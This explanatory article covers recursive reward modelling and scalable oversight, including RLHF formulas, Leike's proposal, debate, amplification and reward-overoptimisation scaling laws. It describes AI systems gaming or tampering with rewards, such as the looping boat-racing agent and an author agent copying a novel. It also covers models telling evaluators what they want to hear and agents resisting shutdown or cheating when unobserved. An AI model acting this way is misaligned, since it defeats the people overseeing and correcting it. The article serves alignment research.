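# Recursive Reward Modelling: How It Works and What It Assumes

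## Reward models and the limits of human judgement

Recursive reward modelling is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. AI assistants, themselves trained on human feedback, help people judge the next and more capable system, and those assisted judgements become its training signal. Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher who has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, has been its main proponent since 2018. The proposal builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT but depends on people being able to tell good work from bad.

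### What to achieve and how to achieve it

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model and the actions are the words of its reply. The agent receives numerical rewards along the way, and training adjusts the policy to increase their total.

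Games already provide these numbers, since an Atari game keeps score and a game of Go has a winner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that answering emails or running a business comes with no such number. A hand-written substitute can go badly wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike gives the example of a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an agent for points. The agent found a lagoon where the point-giving buoys kept reappearing and circled there instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in ways the designers did not intend. But designers do not want to forbid all surprises. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in one game with a move that no human would have played.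 Both programs did something a person would not do, and only the goal of the task determines which one counts as a success.

Reward modelling is a way to communicate a goal without writing it as a formula. Leike and colleagues separate the "What?", which is the user's goal, from the "How?", which is the behaviour that achieves it. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from human feedback to score behaviour, and a policy then learns by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. People only have to recognise good behaviour. For example, Leike can see from a video whether an agent is doing a backflip, though he cannot do one himself. People also don't have to work out which of a thousand earlier moves deserves credit for a good result, because the learning algorithm does that. A policy can therefore become better at the task than the people who judge it, which is much harder to achieve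 by copying human demonstrations.

### One round of training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this work on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The software cuts the policy's behaviour into clips one or two seconds long. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. The software updates the reward model to fit all the choices collected so far, while the policy trains on the latest scores and produces new behaviour for the next clips. All three processes run at the same time. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With about an hour of such feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward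 by hand.

Turning choices into scores takes one formula. Write r(A) for the reward model's score for output A and r(B) for its score for output B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. For video clips, r is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip's steps. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

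Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 times in 100. With a gap of 0, it would predict 50 times in 100, and with a gap of 3, about 95.

Now a person compares the two answers and picks B. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so it is −log(0.27), or 1.31. If the person had picked A, the loss would have been only 0.31. Training reduces the loss by raising r(B) relative to r(A). The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores is nearly three times as large as it would have been for A, because the model gave B the lower probability. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, since predictions depend only on the gaps between scores.

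The formula allows for some inconsistency, since it predicts how often a person will prefer one clip to another. But it implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is far better, and in practice they sometimes do even then. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

OpenAI extended the method to general-purpose language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking produces a lot of data for the reward model with little labelling effort. Finally, OpenAI trained the policy on the reward model's scores, minus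 a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started as. The penalty is needed because optimising too hard for an imperfect score produces answers that score well but are not good.

The result, InstructGPT, was a striking success as measured by contractors' preferences. They preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgements they had been trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. So a reward model was about as good at predicting a contractor's choice as another contractor was. At that point there is little to gain from fitting the judgements more closely, and their quality matters more.

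### When people cannot judge the output

The preference formula predicts whether a person will pick A over B, not whether A is better. The difference rarely matters much for short answers to everyday questions. But OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) called it a fundamental limitation of RLHF, because models would come to do work that people find much harder to evaluate, such as finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper.

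In an example with invented numbers, a policy produces two versions of a payment system, each 200,000 lines long. Version A is tidy and well documented, but it contains a flaw that lets an attacker skip the login under rare conditions. Version B is clumsy but secure. Reviewers with one afternoon read a few files of each version and pick A four times out of five. The reward model that best fits these choices scores A higher than B by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. It predicts the reviewers' choices exactly but ranks the two versions in the wrong order.

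More data will not help, because ten times as many comparisons would only estimate the 1.39 more precisely, and more training against that score would produce more code that is tidy but insecure. Random mistakes average out over many reviewers, but the reward model learns the mistakes that reviewers share. Training then favours outputs that cause those mistakes. This is why OpenAI warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear instead of the truth.

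Long research papers pose a further problem because the reader sees only the write-up. Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a series of experiments and writes a paper about them. To evaluate the paper, someone has to check that the agent ran the experiments correctly, that the text reflects the results, and whether the finding is new and interesting. A reader who skips the first two steps is mostly judging the writing. They also list other outputs that people cannot judge by direct inspection. Machine code is too technical for most people, and a folded protein is too complex. A new gene released into an ecosystem may cause damage years after the evaluation is due. They conclude that reward modelling cannot solve tasks like these if humans evaluate the results without help.

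How close this limit is depends on the task. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that for most work, people could still read and understand what models produced. He also observed that much of current practice depends on this, from writing training data to reading transcripts of what a model did. He expected many of these methods to no longer work in the same way once models act in ways that people do not understand on many tasks. He called this the hard problem of alignment and considered it unsolved.

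Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge reliably or quickly by themselves. The concern about time came before the concern about reliability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That is too long to spend on every training example, so they use quicker signals, such as visible dirt on the floor, and the robot may learn to satisfy those signals instead of the user. This problem would disappear if people had unlimited time to inspect the robot's work.

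*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". More time would not solve this problem, since a judge who lacks the skill may study the output for a week and still be unable to evaluate it. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Filan that he used the term for techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. His definition is narrower because it specifies one kind of remedy. Recursive reward modelling is a remedy of this kind, as is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

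### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

The payment system is a case of outer misalignment because the reward fails to express what people want. A policy can also go wrong under a perfect reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward exactly when the office is clean, and the desks in every training office are already spotless. A robot that learns to pursue a clean office and one that learns to pursue only a clean floor will both earn full reward, so training favours neither, and the difference shows only when someone spills coffee on a desk. The robot that pursues a clean floor is an example of inner misalignment, in which a trained model pursues a goal other than the one its reward expressed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) drew the distinction and traced the problem to the fact that machine learning selects models by their outputs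 on the training data, not by the objective that produced those outputs. *What is inner alignment?* (Leike, 2022) gives a toy example with slot machines that display a row of numbers instead of a payout. A network that learns to play them has to infer which numbers go with reward, and it can get this wrong. Recursive reward modelling is a proposal for getting the reward right. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike said that even with the right reward function one still has to find an agent that is good at optimising it, and he counted learned goals of this kind among the open questions.

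### From a research problem to a company's main direction

The remedies that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 were ways to make do with a small amount of human judgement. An agent might see its true reward on only a few of its attempts and learn proxies that were easier to observe for the rest. These ideas did not improve the quality of the judgement. In 2018, Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed to improve it by having agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate a more capable agent. They wrote that success was not guaranteed and that the paper should not be taken as a plan that would achieve alignment if executed. A year later, Leike still described the recursive part as "only in the idea stage". To test it, he needed tasks that were too hard for people to evaluate directly but easy enough for the AI of 2019, and few such tasks existed.

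Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021, and language models soon made such tasks easier to find. In August 2022 OpenAI wrote that its main direction for assisting human evaluation was based on recursive reward modelling, and cited models that summarised books or criticised their own answers. Its larger aim was to build AI that does alignment research, with people increasingly reviewing that research instead of doing it themselves, so the plan depends heavily on the reviewers.

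In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead it, with 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. The announcement said that RLHF would not scale to superintelligence because people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It did not mention recursive reward modelling by name, but it listed scalable oversight as one of several lines of work, along with automated interpretability and deliberately training misaligned models to test whether the team's methods would catch them.

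The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI folded the work into its other research teams, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company had put too little computing power into the problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that there was a lot more to do, and Greg Brockman, the president, said OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never fulfilled the 20% pledge. These events are not evidence for or against the method, which had barely been tested.

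Leike continued the work at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reported that the company's scalable oversight research had focused for much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, where success is difficult to evaluate reliably, and had not made much progress. He did not really know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic had reliable labels did not benefit from reasoning, so the techniques had little to add. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

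## How reward modelling is applied recursively

Reviewers with one afternoon cannot compare two payment systems of 200,000 lines of code each. Leike and colleagues propose giving such reviewers AI assistants that are also trained by reward modelling. The proposal only makes sense if an assistant's work, such as a list of security flaws, is easier to judge than the payment system itself.

### Each agent helps to train the next

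The user first trains an agent, A1, by ordinary reward modelling to help judge the work of another agent, A2. A1's task is one that the user can judge without help. The user then trains A2 with A1's assistance, A3 with A2's assistance, and so on. Each agent before the last helps the user train the next one, and the last does the job that the user originally wanted done.

At each step, A(k−1) receives a piece of A(k)'s work, x, and produces y to help the user evaluate x. The user sees both and gives feedback on x, for example by preferring it to another piece of work. A(k)'s training is otherwise ordinary reward modelling.

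An assistant can help by supplying background information, summarising large amounts of data, interpreting A(k)'s internal workings, or solving a sub-problem that the user has split off. It does not have to deliver a verdict. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike gave the example of an amateur who knows the rules of chess but cannot quickly tell whether a position is checkmate. An assistant that colours the squares under threat makes this much easier, and the amateur still makes the decision.

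In the original scheme, agents assist a person, and each reward model learns from that person's feedback. Later descriptions often obscure this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hierarchy of reward models in which higher-level models supervise the others, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes reward models that give feedback to other models. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams the causal influences in several safety proposals. In its diagram of reward modelling, some process turns the agent's behaviour and the user's preferences into feedback data, and the reward depends on those data. When the scheme is recursive, the earlier agents become part of that process. There is therefore a person at every level, who may notice, for example, that a summary does not match the text.

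Most work has several aspects to judge, which turns the chain of agents into a tree. In the interview, Leike imagined an agent that designs computer chips. Even an expert could not understand the whole design, but the user can list what matters about it, such as its speed and how hot it gets. For each item, the user defines a task for a helper agent, such as writing a document about the chip's thermal properties. If that document is also too hard to judge, the user asks what would make it good and defines further helpers. This continues until the tasks are simple enough for a person to judge directly. The user plans the tree from the top down but trains the agents from the bottom up, moving to the next level once the helpers below work well.

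Running the whole tree for every chip design would be impractical. Leike therefore proposed distilling it into a single model that predicts what all the agents and people in the tree would conclude together, and using those predictions as the main agent's reward. The tree then only has to produce enough judgements to train the model.

Leike and colleagues describe training the agents in sequence because that is easier to follow, but they suspect it would make more sense to train them all at the same time. That way, each assistant would learn from the kind of work it will have to assess. Suppose an assistant learns to find bugs in the clumsy code of an early programming agent. As the programming agent improves, its bugs become rarer and subtler, and the assistant has had no practice with them. If both agents train together, the assistant keeps practising on the latest code. The agents could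 also share parameters, or be copies of one agent that play different roles in an adversarial game.

The hope that later agents will be aligned rests on an argument that resembles a proof by induction. If A1 is aligned, and a user with an aligned assistant always trains an aligned successor, then every later agent is aligned too. The argument holds only if errors do not accumulate from one level to the next, which the paper leaves as an open question.

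### A novel and its reviewers

One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each novel has 150,000 words and that the user reads 250 words a minute. The user would need 20 hours to compare two novels, but only a few seconds to compare two clips of an Atari game.

So the user gets an assistant that summarises the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Leike and colleagues argue that each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires writing much less text. Most educated people could do them.

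The user first trains the assistant, which reads a 5,000-word chapter and writes two reports on it. The user spends 20 minutes reading the same chapter and picks the better report. Once the assistant writes good chapter reports, the author agent writes two novels and the assistant writes a 1,500-word report on each. The user reads both reports in 12 minutes, looks up a few passages, and picks a novel.

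| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in training | The assistant | The author |
| What it produces | Reports on plot, characters, grammar and prose | Novels |
| What the user reads | A chapter and two reports on it | Reports on two novels, and a few passages |
| What the user decides | Which report is more accurate and useful | Which novel is better |
| What learns from the decision | The reward model for reports | The reward model for novels |

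This version has a gap, because the user checked reports on single chapters but now relies on reports about whole books. To check a summary of an entire plot, the user would have to read the book, which the assistant is supposed to make unnecessary. One remedy is to test the assistant on published novels that the user already knows. Another is to add a level, where an assistant that summarises chapters helps the user judge one that summarises books. The user needs this help for aspects such as plot and character development, but can judge spelling, fluency and tone from a single paragraph.

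Leike and colleagues also compare the scheme to a company. Each manager evaluates only the people who report to them, with help from other teams, and raises or lowers their pay. The manager's boss does the same, and so on up to the chief executive. The user teaches employees to do their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and gives the chief executive instructions. As the number of levels grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the details to agents that have earned trust. A familiar problem with this arrangement in companies is that employees learn which results their manager looks at and neglect the rest.

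### Aspects that nobody checks

The evaluation therefore has to be broken down in a way that covers everything that matters. If the user neglects one aspect of the result, Leike and colleagues warn, the new agent might optimise it in an arbitrary direction. The assistant in the example reports on plot, characters, grammar and prose, but not on originality. An author agent could take a popular novel, change the names, and do well on every report. All the reports would be accurate, so a better assistant for the same four tasks would not expose the copying. Training would favour copying, because it is an easy way to get a good plot.

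The proposed remedy is to use agents for the breakdown as well. One agent suggests how to divide up the evaluation, and another points out aspects that the suggestion leaves out. The user then only has to recognise that a missing aspect, such as originality, belongs on the list, which is easier than thinking of it. Rohin Shah noted in his Alignment Newsletter summary of Leike's interview that a person would do the breakdown for now, and that recursive reward modelling could in principle automate it.

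This helps with oversights but not with blind spots that the user and the agents share. The critic learns from the user's reactions, so if it names a real omission and the user dismisses it, it learns not to mention that kind of omission again. Leike and colleagues suggest also using real-world outcomes as feedback. The author of the copied novel would soon complain to the publisher, but feedback on a new gene in an ecosystem might come years too late.

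### A plan and its largest weakness

Agents can criticise finished work in the same way. Leike gave an example in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), the Alignment Forum post that announced the paper. One agent proposes a plan, x, and another names y, the largest weakness in the plan. The user decides whether y is a weakness and how serious it is, then takes this into account when judging x. The user's judgement of y trains the critic, and the user's judgement of x trains the planner.

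Say a clinic wants to move its patient records to a new computer system, and the planner suggests switching everything over on a Sunday night. To a user who knows little about computers, this looks cheap and quick. The critic points out that the clinic would have no way to return to the old system if the new one failed on Monday morning. The user had not thought of this but can see at once that it is serious, and rejects the plan. Next the planner suggests running both systems for a month. The critic now has to look for a different problem, perhaps that the two copies of a record might stop matching.

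Let φ(x, y) mean that plan x passes after the user has considered weakness y. The planner can succeed if

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

or in words, if there is a plan x that passes for every weakness y. The symbols ∃ and ∀ are called quantifiers. Ordinary reward modelling has only one of them, ∃x φ(x), since the agent just needs a plan that the user likes. With a critic, the user can test a plan against every possible weakness while hearing about only one. If the critic always picks the most serious weakness and the plan survives it, the plan would have survived the others too.

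Another agent that defends the plan against the criticism would add a third quantifier, giving ∃x ∀y ∃z. Leike and colleagues say that with k levels, the scheme can target problems with k alternating quantifiers. They add that mathematicians can write basically every formal statement they care about with a finite number of these, and take this as a sign that the scheme covers a very general range of tasks. That inference is a big step, because a mathematician's "for every" often covers infinitely many numbers, while a user can only judge plans and objections of limited length.

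The analogy also assumes that the critic always finds a plan's worst weakness, but a real critic may miss it. If it overlooks the missing way back and names the cost of training staff instead, the Sunday-night plan passes. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, who had developed a related approach at OpenAI, called the analogy loose for a similar reason, since the agents do not really find the optimal action at each step.

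### How hard a problem the recursion can reach

The analogy comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which examines how difficult a problem a limited judge can supervise. Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If this judge answers questions alone, it can handle the class of problems called P. If an agent proposes solutions and the judge only checks them, they can handle the class called NP, which includes problems such as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but checking one is quick.

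An opponent who points out flaws lets the judge decide problems one class higher, those of the form ∃x ∀y, and each further exchange raises the class by one more. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues stress that these are only analogies and that they do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

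Leike and colleagues put ordinary reward modelling at NP and expected more from each added level. Hubinger (2020), however, credited recursive reward modelling only with NP in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He contrasted it with a version of debate in which the debaters can question earlier copies of each other. That version reaches NEXP, a much larger class in which even checking a solution can take exponential time. Hubinger seems to have taken NP as the result for the whole recursive scheme because it is the only class that Leike and colleagues name. Their NP result was also a lower bound on what the scheme could do.

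In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger wrote that the original proof understated the scheme's power, and he put the scheme at PSPACE, the same class as ordinary debate. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, published in July 2020, he raised this to EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

His proofs assume a person who can carry out one step of a long computation. The person works out the next state from the current one and asks the model what the final result will be from there. The person then rewards the model according to how close its answer for the current state is to that result. A model that earns the highest possible reward must be right when one step remains, so it must also be right when two steps remain, and so on back to the start. For the EXP result, the person asks about a single cell of the computer's memory at a single moment,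 because the numbers that identify the cell and the moment stay short even when the computation is exponentially long.

Commenters disagreed about what this means in practice. One argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so nobody can build the optimal models in the proofs, and arguments that an optimal model is safe do not establish that a real one is. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, but objected to treating a person as a polynomial-time algorithm. People can solve small NP-complete puzzles but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they cannot be used to predict whether an assistant will help enough when a reviewer has one afternoon to check 200,000 lines of code.

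### Amplification, expert reasoning and debate

A commenter under Vika's post could not see where alternating quantifiers came in. In their example, an agent computes 1+2+3+4 by splitting it into 1+2, 3+4, and the sum of the two results, and nothing in this process corresponds to "for every". Leike replied that this sounded like a different method, imitating expert reasoning. In recursive reward modelling, the agent can add the numbers by any method, and the user splits up only the evaluation of its answer.

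Leike and colleagues illustrate the imitation of expert reasoning with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask for the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. If six million people each eat one pineapple a year and pineapples are stored for one week, the answer is 6,000,000 / 52, or about 115,000. (The paper supplies the questions but not these numbers.) A model learns from the expert how to choose such subquestions and combine the answers, and engineers can then run it faster or in many copies. The expert has to demonstrate the reasoning, whereas a user in recursive reward modelling only has to judge the result, though they may also comment on how the agent reached it. Leike and colleagues thought that imitation aimed for more interpretable and trustworthy agents but might not be economically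 competitive.

Both methods belong to the broader framework of iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) begins with a person, H, and an agent, X, that answers at random. H answers questions with the help of several copies of X, and X learns to predict the answers they reach together. At first the copies are useless, so X learns the easy answers that H can give alone. H can then hand easy subquestions to X and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn. As this process repeats, X improves, and H working with the copies remains slightly more capable than X alone.

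Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break down a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program stood in for the human expert, so the experiment did not test whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks, as the researchers acknowledge.

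Hubinger compares recursive reward modelling with imitative amplification, using Amp(M) to denote a person with access to a model M. In imitative amplification, M learns to imitate Amp(M). In recursive reward modelling, M learns to maximise a reward that a reward model has learned from Amp(M)'s feedback. With perfect imitation, imitative amplification would be equivalent to a huge tree of people consulting one another. A model trained on reward can learn long-term strategies and come up with ideas that no person would produce. Hubinger considered this an advantage, but also a danger because it is much harder to understand what a tree of reward-maximising models would do. The models might even compete for control of the tree if they valued the final output differently.

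In debate, two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than exposing a lie. After training, the agents can answer without debating.

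More recent versions of debate look even more like the planner and the critic. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one AI answers a question, another debates whether the answer is correct, and a human judgement at the end rewards both. But a single verdict in a debate settles both agents' rewards, so that one gains what the other loses, whereas in recursive reward modelling the user judges the help separately. Good help also doesn't have to count against the work being judged. For example, a plot summary may well make a novel look better. Leike acknowledged that his example comes close to a short debate when the help is a criticism and the plan can only pass or fail, but he added that in practice the judgements can be graded, the work does not have to be text, and the human is more closely involved.

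| Scheme | What is split up | How the agent learns | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | The evaluation of the work | By earning high scores from a reward model that learned from assisted judgements | Judges the work with help, and judges the help |
| Imitating expert reasoning | The expert's reasoning | By copying the expert's steps | Demonstrates the steps |
| Iterated amplification, as tested in 2018 | The question | By predicting the answers that H and copies of the agent reach together | Chooses subquestions and combines the answers (a program did this in the test) |
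| Debate | The dispute, along one line of argument | By winning against another agent | Picks the winner |

It is unknown which of these methods works best for AI agents in real use. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls it premature to rank recursive reward modelling against debate on the current evidence.

### Whether the proposal was new

Computer scientist Wei Dai asked on the forum whether the proposal was a subset of Christiano's research agenda, since Christiano had already written about something very similar. If so, Dai was happy that more people would work on Christiano's approach, but disappointed that DeepMind probably had no approach of its own that might succeed if Christiano's failed.

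Leike's short answer was "I'm not entirely sure." While developing the idea, he and his co-authors had taken amplification to mean what they later called imitating expert reasoning, which is quite different. He now understood amplification as a framework so broad that it included debate and even AlphaGo, and it was not obvious to him what it would exclude.

Christiano said that recursive reward modelling fits his framework, though he understood that the DeepMind researchers had arrived at it mostly independently. The framework alternates between amplification, which makes an agent more capable, and distillation, which trains an efficient new agent from the stronger system. He liked it because it divides the alignment problem into two problems that look easier: showing that amplification preserves alignment, and showing that distillation does. Debate did not seem to fit this pattern at first,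 but he and Geoffrey Irving believed that it was nearly equivalent to amplification, so probably either both would work or neither would.

Wei Dai argued that Christiano had already proposed applying reward modelling recursively, and Dai was right about the core idea. A month before the DeepMind paper, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had also listed learning a reward function from the assisted person as future work, and suspected that many important applications would need it. The DeepMind paper describes the scheme as an instance of iterated amplification. Its contribution was to develop the idea for agents that act in the world as well as answer questions, and to describe the problems that could stop it from working.

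## First assumption: human intentions can be learned from feedback

Every agent in the chain learns from a reward model, so the scheme fails if reward models cannot capture what users want. Leike and colleagues' first assumption is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They argue that this cannot be extraordinarily hard, because most people learn what others want. Intentions involve many fuzzy concepts, but machine learning handles those well. For example, nobody has a formula that separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but a neural network learns the difference from enough labelled examples. Some intentions may have no crisp definition, in which case learning may be the only way to convey them.

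Leike and colleagues also thought that learning intentions might get easier as agents improved. An agent that handles a broad range of real-world tasks may already have concepts such as fairness and cooperation, so the user would only have to point to them instead of teaching them from scratch. The success of InstructGPT's reward models is consistent with this idea.

The comparison with cats and dogs is incomplete, because an image classifier mostly processes ordinary photographs, while a reward model has to score outputs from a policy that is being trained to get high scores. Some of those outputs score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

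### A correct reward function exists on paper

Leike and colleagues wanted reward modelling to address a range of problems at once, such as agents resisting being switched off, causing needless side effects, or cheating when nobody is watching. A user would object to all of these, so a reward function that reflects the user's intentions would penalise them.

The paper justifies this ambition with a short proof that such a function exists. A history is everything an agent has seen and done so far. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends and avoids all these problems. If H is not empty, we can define a reward function r that rewards the agent every few steps if its history belongs to H, and gives it nothing otherwise. An agent that maximizes its reward under r will stay within H.

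The proof takes H as given, but the hard part is finding out what belongs to H. An agent that only writes 100-word replies from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^470 possible replies, so no set of human judgements could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. The reward model has to infer from those judgements how humans would judge the rest. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, it also matters whether the reward model has enough capacity to represent r, can learn r from a reasonable amount of data, and generalises correctly, and whether the trained agent's behaviour comes close enough to H.

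### More optimisation can make the results worse

Whether a reward model is "sufficiently" accurate depends partly on how hard the policy optimises. Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 correctly and gives the remaining one a far higher score than any good answer. A user who gets the policy's first answer will see a bad one once in 1,000 times. If the software instead generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of a bad one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 5,000 answers, it is over 99%. The reward model is the same in all three cases, so the user cannot judge whether it is good enough from its accuracy on ordinary answers alone.

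In an early demonstration using Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) froze their best fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted, a result that Leike and colleagues reproduce. When people keep giving feedback during training, they can spot such tricks and correct the reward model. This remedy depends on people recognising the tricks, which is easy in an Atari game but hard in 200,000 lines of code.

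Leike and colleagues call this reward gaming, and distinguish it from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Players of *Super Mario World*, for example, can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could do the same to raise its score. Better software security may prevent tampering, but preventing gaming requires a better reward model. Leike and colleagues considered whether people can improve reward models enough in practice to be arguably one of the biggest open questions, and possibly the approach's greatest weakness.

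### The shape of the decline

Measuring how true reward changes during optimisation takes an enormous number of judgements. To avoid the expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the smaller models' scores.

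The true reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimisation. They plotted it against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the policy it started as. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R follows

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

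In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the software keeps the one the learned reward model scores highest. The numbers a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. Roughly, a describes how fast optimisation helps at first, and b describes how fast the reward model's errors offset that gain.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

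| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A reward of 0 is the starting policy's average, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The reward peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2 here. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten, even though the chosen answer scores higher on the learned reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000.

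For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, which are also invented values, this is at a d of about 2.7, and the true reward returns to zero at about 7.4. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain, so a given KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

Random error alone would not produce this decline. If the learned score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would always raise the true reward on average. If the noise and the true reward had equal variance, for example, each extra point of score would bring an average of half a point of true reward. Since the true reward fell, the errors must have followed a different pattern, such as growing larger for unusual answers.

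Larger reward models and more data delayed or softened the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. This result is mildly encouraging for a scheme that trains ever more capable agents, though a fivefold difference in size is a small test. A penalty on KL divergence, like the one used for InstructGPT, worked much like stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward a policy could reach at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

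### Much more feedback buys a little more optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of feedback changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If people make M comparisons and the policy's KL divergence may not exceed K, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

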